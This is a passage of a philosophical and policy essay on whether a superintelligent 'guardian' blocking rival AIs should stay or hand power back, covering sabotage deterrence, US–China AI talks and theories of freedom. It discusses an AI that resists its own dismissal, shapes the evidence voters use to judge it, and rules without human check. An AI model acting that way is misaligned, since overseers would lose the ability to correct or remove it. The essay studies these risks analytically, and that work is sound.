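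Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, said on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that he might have put the plan's steps in the wrong order. In the scenario, nothing important happens until the United States and China reach a deal. He now thinks strict American rules should come first, because they would be easier to pass and would make a deal with China more likely. People who distrust China usually argue the reverse. This disagreement resembles the one between Baruch and Gromyko, except that a country gives up less by regulating its own companies than by surrendering a nuclear arsenal.

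Plan A would probably rely on AI for much of its enforcement. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. If machines did almost everything else, people probably wouldn't do most of the inspecting. The AIs that did it would be weaker than a superintelligence, but people might come to depend on them in the same way.

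The plan also ends when people build a superintelligence. If it replaced a guardian, people would therefore have about ten years before they faced another superintelligence, with whatever they had learned by then.

Some readers of the scenario were more worried about the regulators. One asked who would control the day-to-day pace of AI, and what would stop them from creating an artificial shortage and profiting from it. Another feared that police hunting for illegal data centres would raid the wrong people. Someone replied that officers can close a data centre and send everyone home, which harms people much less than detaining them. That is true of a large data centre, but if dangerous training could ever be done in a spare room, the police would be searching homes.

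Another reader suggested destroying a large share of the world's AI chips as part of a pause agreement, so that the race could not restart at once if the agreement broke down. In a handover, this might be worth the expense even if the guardian trusted the new institutions, because it would give people time to notice a failure and respond.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A treaty needs countries to trust one another somewhat, or at least to trust the inspectors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose an arrangement that needs less trust, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance over the rest. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could eventually attack data centres physically. If every state expected this, none would try to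 race ahead.

Each state would enforce the arrangement for itself, so a veto could not protect a violator. The arrangement would last as long as states could find and damage one another's projects. It wouldn't require superhuman AI, though states would no doubt use the best AI they had for cyberattacks.

Critics such as Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that states would see enough of their rivals' AI projects to know which ones to stop. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a better algorithm may leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. A state might overlook a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, which could start a war.

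Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. Sabotage may only delay a project, and its owner can try again with better security. If each act of sabotage had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of stopping ten attempts in a row would be about 11%.

A departing guardian could make sabotage more reliable by leaving states better sensors, so that they would be less likely to attack by mistake. But deterrence works on people who have something to lose and know that others can find them. It would do little against a small group with stolen weights, and the guardian would have to worry about such groups as much as about states. Sabotage might therefore be useful as a last resort within a treaty, against violators whom inspectors had found but could not persuade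 to stop.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

Any of these arrangements would need the cooperation, or at least the restraint, of the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The next meeting was to take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

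Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Those differences were plain when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that might stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,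 Bessent says* (2026).

These commitments fall far short of a treaty that could replace a guardian. Neither country has agreed to limit training or admit the other's inspectors. The warning channel could save time after an accident, when both governments want to contain the damage. It would help much less against cheating, because a government with a secret project has no reason to report it.

There has been more movement inside the industry. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development. By September, several company heads had said that development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) identifies competition, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition as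 the main obstacles. Public opinion may be less of an obstacle. In an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined possible legislation that would put independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to employees', and let the government block models that failed safety tests. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, want to go much further and outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

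If only one country imposed a 90-day wait and foreign competitors were only months behind, its companies could lose much of their lead with each new model. Amodei therefore also wants coordination with China, but he says that any agreement with an authoritarian government must deal with the risk that the government will secretly break it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A law that covers only American companies does not solve this verification problem, but it would at least give evaluators practice in judging real systems, which people would need before they could take over the task of stopping rivals.

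### Agreeing before anyone leads

It may be easier to agree on these things before anyone has a superintelligence. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win a race, the winner gets everything, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves nothing for either. Each then has a 45% chance of getting everything, so both would do better with a guaranteed half. Now suppose one pulls ahead and would have a 90% chance of winning if there were no catastrophe. Its chance of getting everything is now 81%, and the other's is 9%. Both could still gain from a deal, but the leader would want at least 81% of the total.

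Cooperation may also increase the total wealth to be shared. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that countries in a race may sabotage one another, and that a smaller share of a much richer world could be worth more than everything the winner could expect from the race. It adds that AI could help rivals reach a deal they would otherwise be afraid to discuss. Each side could send an AI delegate that knew its secrets, and the delegates could negotiate, report only the agreed terms and forget everything else.

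Some companies have made similar promises. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Both commitments require little of a company while success is distant, so a company can easily accept them and later abandon them.

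An advance agreement would be harder to abandon if developers built it into the AI itself. Countries could agree on how a guardian should hand over its task, then let one another's engineers check that each system in training would follow the agreement. Whichever country built superintelligence first, its system would already be committed to handing over the task on terms the others had accepted. If the engineers could not be sure of that, the agreement would still give people a public standard for judging the guardian, but no way to enforce it.

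The terms could cover the questions over which the Baruch Plan failed: who gives up what first, who decides whether the inspectors are ready, and whether anyone has a veto. A country that doesn't know whether it will be the leader or a follower has a reason to want answers it could accept in either position.

The physicist Niels Bohr saw the advantage of talking early. In 1944, he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control of the atomic bomb before the first one was built. That September, they rejected his proposal and agreed that someone should make sure he was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

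## If it stays only to block rivals, are people free, and should it leave anyway?

Until people can stop rival superintelligences themselves, a guardian might stay and block only attempts to build one. It would make no other laws and settle no disputes, so a person who never tried to build a rival could live her whole life without encountering it.

On one common view, she is almost completely free. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes Isaiah Berlin's idea of "negative" liberty, the ability to act without obstruction by other people. The guardian stops her from doing only one thing, which she never wanted to do. Republicans such as Pettit would call her unfree, because the guardian could obstruct her in anything and she could not prevent it. A defender of negative liberty can reply that her freedom depends on how likely the guardian is to interfere, and that a one-in-a-million chance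 hardly reduces it. Republicans answer that the chance is low only because the guardian keeps it low.

### Kindness without control

Sparrow considers several ways a friendly superintelligence might leave people free. It might interfere only when this served their interests, but he replies that a dictator who did the same would still be a dictator. It might also ask people what they wanted and do it, like the executive branch of a government with a human legislature. He finds some merit in this, but holds that citizens must also be able to stop a government that fails to convince them, by overthrowing it as a last resort. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would listen to them only as long as it chose to.

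A superintelligence's makers might try to guarantee that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas, but he thinks the system would still dominate people because it could harm them if it wanted to. To leave them free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a system with that limit would count as an agent. A fixed design could also keep the system following one idea of people's interests even after they had changed their minds.

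He also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye as equals, without fear or flattery. People would fail it with a superintelligence. They would have a reason to pander to it, as cats and dogs please their owners to get food, and worrying about its reaction would make it harder for them to plan. Under the most modest guardian, this would mainly affect people whose work came close to what it forbids. A chemist whom the guardian had never contacted might still drop a large computer simulation in case it mistook the simulation for a rival.

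Sparrow concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all. This advice is for people who can still choose a world without superintelligence. He doesn't say what an existing superintelligence should do, and its departure would not restore the earlier world, because other groups would know that they could build one. He allows that people might have to agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though he regards this as a threat and not a promise. The prospect of a dangerous rival within months could be such a circumstance.

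### The same argument against God

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) applies Sparrow's reasoning to God. If people should want to be free, and so should not want anything to exist that could interfere with them at will, then they should not want God to exist either. This is awkward for anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument but would like there to be a God.

Luck's comparison needs only a God at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly superintelligence. He finds no difference that would spare God the same objection. God's goodness gives people no control over him. He might consult them before sending a flood, but they could not remove him if he ignored their answer. Nor could they look him in the eye as equals. God also cannot want to do wrong, yet people usually think of him as an agent. If they are right, a superintelligence that could not want to harm people might be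 an agent too, despite Sparrow's doubts.

Luck suggests instead that people should not want complete freedom. He imagines a future in which a friendly superintelligence helps people develop new technologies that make them decadent. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack any alien civilization that might threaten them. If the superintelligence cannot act against their interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. Luck thinks it is plainly better if the superintelligence can act against their interests and stops them, even though they then have a master.

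He says people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have alongside a power that interferes only when this is right. Such a power would not prevent every wrong. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that ability would deprive children of care and intimacy. He uses this example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

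Like the system that protects the aliens, a guardian against rivals stops some people from endangering everyone else. But a republican can accept that someone should have the power to stop an atrocity without accepting that this power should be beyond anyone's control. An army that answered to everyone affected, including the aliens, could also stop the attack. Luck's story has no such army, and the case for the guardian likewise depends on nobody else being able to stop rivals.

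Luck concludes that the loss of freedom would not make a friendly superintelligence bad, provided it was the right kind of master, but he is not confident that it would be. In his comparison, God is good by definition, whereas people would have to judge for themselves whether the superintelligence was good, and they could not get rid of it if they judged wrongly.

### Keeping the power to its purpose

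Suppose a rival has hidden copies of itself in hospitals and power stations in forty countries. To defeat it, the guardian has to find the copies, cut off their electricity and overcome any weapons they have seized. With the same abilities, the guardian could black out any city or disarm any government. If it caught every rival project early, the guardian would need less force, but it could still shut down the computers that run banks and hospitals.

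A constitution could forbid these things. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a superintelligence with a limited public task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers. They have to renew the system's authority periodically, and the constitution lets them suspend or dissolve it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

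He finds three ways its task could grow anyway. Legislatures might see how well it worked and vote to give it more to do. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, it might exceed its powers, succeed, and win approval afterwards. The boundaries of its task would also be unclear, because the problems of government overlap.

Even a guardian that only blocked rivals would have trouble deciding where that job ended. It would have to decide whether a drug company's research system was becoming a rival, and then whether to close the factory that supplied its chips. A politician who campaigned to abolish the guardian might help rivals more than any factory could. The guardian could believe it was only stopping rivals and still end up controlling science, trade and elections.

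Rost thinks better institutions might keep the task from growing, for example if an independent body ruled on its boundaries and governments agreed in advance what the system could do in a crisis. He is less hopeful about domination. To curb a domineering institution, republicans usually strengthen oversight, narrow its powers or replace its officials. That can work at a central bank, even though its governors know more about monetary policy than legislators do. Legislators have their own economists and can choose new governors. Even if the bank explains its decisions badly, they can judge it by whether inflation is on target.

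These checks would all fail together with a superintelligence, because each depends on overseers who can judge the superintelligence's work for themselves. If it closed a laboratory, people would have to take its word that the laboratory was dangerous. In Rost's view, the domination comes from the gap in ability, so changing the institution would not remove it.

The Roman dictatorship carried some of the same dangers. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months. Rost cites Cincinnatus, who took office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. He argues that the arrangement worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to give up power, and would have suffered for keeping it. A guardian would have no such consequences to fear. Rost leaves open the possibility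 that it might still accept correction because people's trust helped it do its job.

Rost's tests might seem to guarantee his conclusion, because he takes them from theories in which citizens must be able to understand and control those who govern them, and applies them to a system that people by definition cannot match. He replies that the tests don't condemn everything, since they give mixed results for existing institutions, but humans run all those institutions. Someone who thinks good outcomes alone can justify power could accept his whole analysis and still prefer the guardian.

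According to Hamilton, the philosophers Sparks and Jayaram argue that automated government could leave people freer than human government, because an algorithm has no will to impose on anyone, applies rules without discretion, and is not swayed by hunger or pride. This reasoning applies much better to a simple lock that nobody can redirect than to a superintelligence that makes plans and decides what counts as a rival. Sparks and Jayaram also accept that people could still be dominated if the algorithm only transmitted its creators' will.

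### Who could dominate whom

If the guardian stays, everyone has the same master, and nobody else has a superintelligence to use against other people. People can still dominate each other by ordinary means, because a guardian that interferes only with rivals will stop a dictator from building a superintelligence but will not free the dictator's prisoners.

If the guardian leaves and other groups race to replace it, people may get a worse master even if the next system is aligned. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) takes up the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that a fully aligned system would do whatever its operators wanted. Operators with a near-monopoly on such systems would have far more power than any technology gives people today. They could manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. If several people had access to the system, any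 one of them could try to subjugate the rest of humanity. A misaligned system might instead take over for its own purposes.

Whoever won the race would have the same reason as the first guardian to stop later rivals. People would then live under a guardian again, but this one might care nothing for them and interfere in whatever it liked.

In a third scenario, the guardian leaves and a human regime enforces a ban on superintelligence. Governments and their inspectors could still dominate people. A small country without a seat on the governing council might have to close its data centres because the United States and China ordered it to. But inspectors retire, depend on other people's cooperation, and are no cleverer as a group than the people they inspect. Courts, journalists and voters can therefore hold them to account, at least in countries where those checks work. People would be freest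 in this scenario, if the regime was feasible and lasted.

A guardian that leaves cannot be sure what will follow. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the human regime holds, a 30% chance that someone wins a race and rules everyone, and a 10% chance that nobody survives. If all that matters is whether people have a master, leaving is better, because it gives them a 60% chance of having none, while staying guarantees that they have one. If it also matters how the master behaves and whether people survive, staying could easily be better. As in the earlier model, much depends on how bad it is to live under a guardian.

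A republican can accept the guardian as the lesser evil and still call it domination, just as Sparrow holds that pets with kind owners are still pets. If the guardian agrees with Sparrow, then while it stays it should regard its own power as a continuing harm and keep looking for a way to end that power, even if people seem content.

On the republican view, some kinds of domination are worse than others. Luck notes that, for Pettit, freedom from domination varies in intensity and extent. So a republican can prefer a guardian that people have some influence over to one they can't influence at all, and prefer either to a tyrant.

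On this view, whether the guardian should stay depends on whether non-domination is a goal or a rule. If the goal is to have as little domination as possible, the guardian should stay as long as leaving would probably lead to something worse, and use the time to help people prepare to replace it. If the rule is that nobody may hold such power, it should leave at once, whatever the consequences. The rule seems hard to defend here, because the guardian would end its own wrongdoing by exposing everyone else to a worse master.

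### Control by the wrong people

Making the guardian obedient may not solve the problem, because whoever gives the orders would then have its power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if people can correct a system's goals from outside, they can also give it bad ones. A government or a thief might therefore capture a guardian that people could control.

The danger depends partly on whose goals the system follows and whether it adapts when those goals change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment "static" if a system's goals match a group's goals now, and "dynamic" if they continue to match when the group changes its mind. Dynamic alignment allows more sophisticated misuse because the system keeps following its users through each step of a plan, whereas a statically aligned system's goals may stop matching theirs. A guardian that always obeyed the latest vote would be useful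 to anyone who could rig one, while one with a fixed duty would ignore a rigged vote but also an honest vote to change that duty.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think aligned AI has to be open to misuse. If it is aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, there is nobody left for it to mistreat. In practice, though, others may be able to change its goals. A tiny amount of further training can undo the safety training of current language models, and a dictator could force engineers to use alignment methods for his own purposes. They call their conclusions necessarily speculative, since alignment methods may change a great deal before anyone builds such a system.

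They also expect that a superhuman system that aimed to resist misuse would usually succeed, so the first superintelligence might be well protected against capture. But the better it could resist orders it considered bad, the more people would depend on its judgement of which orders were bad. If it wrongly resisted its own dismissal, people would have no more control over it than over a guardian that had never promised to obey.

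### Leaving without asking

A guardian that leaves without asking anyone makes a decision for billions of people, and that decision might kill them. It might seem to be using unchecked power over them one last time, even though it means to set them free.

It is less clear whether the guardian's departure would be interference in the republican sense. Hamilton quotes Pettit's view that unjust interference involves a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. If a passenger takes a seat on a train without knowing that someone who boards later always sits there, he spoils her plans but does her no injustice. Unlike the passenger, the guardian would know about the danger, but it would not be leaving to worsen anyone's choices. By this test, its departure would not be interference, though it could still be reckless.

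How the superintelligence should leave also depends on what it did earlier. If it had spent 50 years stopping people from building the advanced AI they needed to defend themselves, leaving without warning would be like a landlord forbidding his tenants to dig wells and then cutting off their water. It would owe people time and help to build their own defences before it left.

The guardian's ability to leave whenever it likes also gives it power over people while it stays. If governments depend on its protection, a rumour that it is thinking of leaving could make them drop a law it dislikes. They might flatter it to make it stay, much as Sparrow expects people to flatter a superintelligence to keep it friendly.

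If the guardian stays without asking, it also decides for everyone. Leaving uses unchecked power once and then ends it, as long as the guardian has no successor, while staying means holding that power every day. But leaving is harder to undo. Since neither choice is neutral, there is good reason to consult people first.

### What a vote could settle

Suppose every adult in the world votes every ten years on whether the guardian should stay. If people voted for it to stay because they feared extinction, that fear alone would not make their vote meaningless. A patient can validly consent to an operation because she is afraid of dying, as long as the surgeon did not cause the illness.

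But people also need to be able to withdraw their consent. Hamilton uses Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to someone for locking up the drinks cupboard. If she asked a friend to do it and can have the key back on request, she controls the friend's power over her. If the friend can refuse to return it, she depends on the friend's goodwill, even if she agreed to the arrangement at first. A vote for the guardian to stay is more like the second case. As Rost puts it, democratic authorization becomes nominal when people cannot meaningfully contest what the governor does. A well-meaning guardian would still learn from the vote what people wanted, but the vote would not give people the power to make the guardian comply.

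Voters would also have to decide whether they still needed protection. They might not understand the guardian's reasoning, but they could judge it by its record, as patients do with surgeons. Rost warns that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it. It might, for instance, reveal an especially frightening rival project a week before the vote. Even if the project was real, voters could not easily tell whether it was typical.

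Whoever designed the ballot might also decide the result. Suppose the guardian could stay, leave now, or hand over gradually. A third of voters most want it to stay and least want it to leave now. Another third most want a gradual handover and least want the guardian to stay. The rest most want it to leave now, but would rather it stayed than risk a long handover. In head-to-head votes, staying beats a gradual handover, a gradual handover beats leaving now, and leaving now beats staying, each by two to one, so no option beats both of the others.

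If people vote first between staying and a gradual handover, staying wins but then loses to leaving now. If they vote first between a gradual handover and leaving now, the handover wins but then loses to staying. A guardian that set the order could get either result while counting every vote correctly, so people would have to set the order themselves.

Voters would want different things from the guardian's departure. A government close to building its own superintelligence would have a strong reason to campaign for the guardian to leave, and might say it was defending freedom. Its citizens might vote with it because they expected to be on the winning side. A majority could then vote for the guardian to go and, in effect, choose who rules everyone else.

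A higher threshold, such as two-thirds, would make this less likely. It would also partly protect children and later generations, who could vote again if the guardian stayed but might never get to vote on bringing it back if it left. But just over a third of voters could then keep everyone else under the guardian for as long as they liked. A republican would see that as a serious drawback even if the guardian interfered only with rivals.
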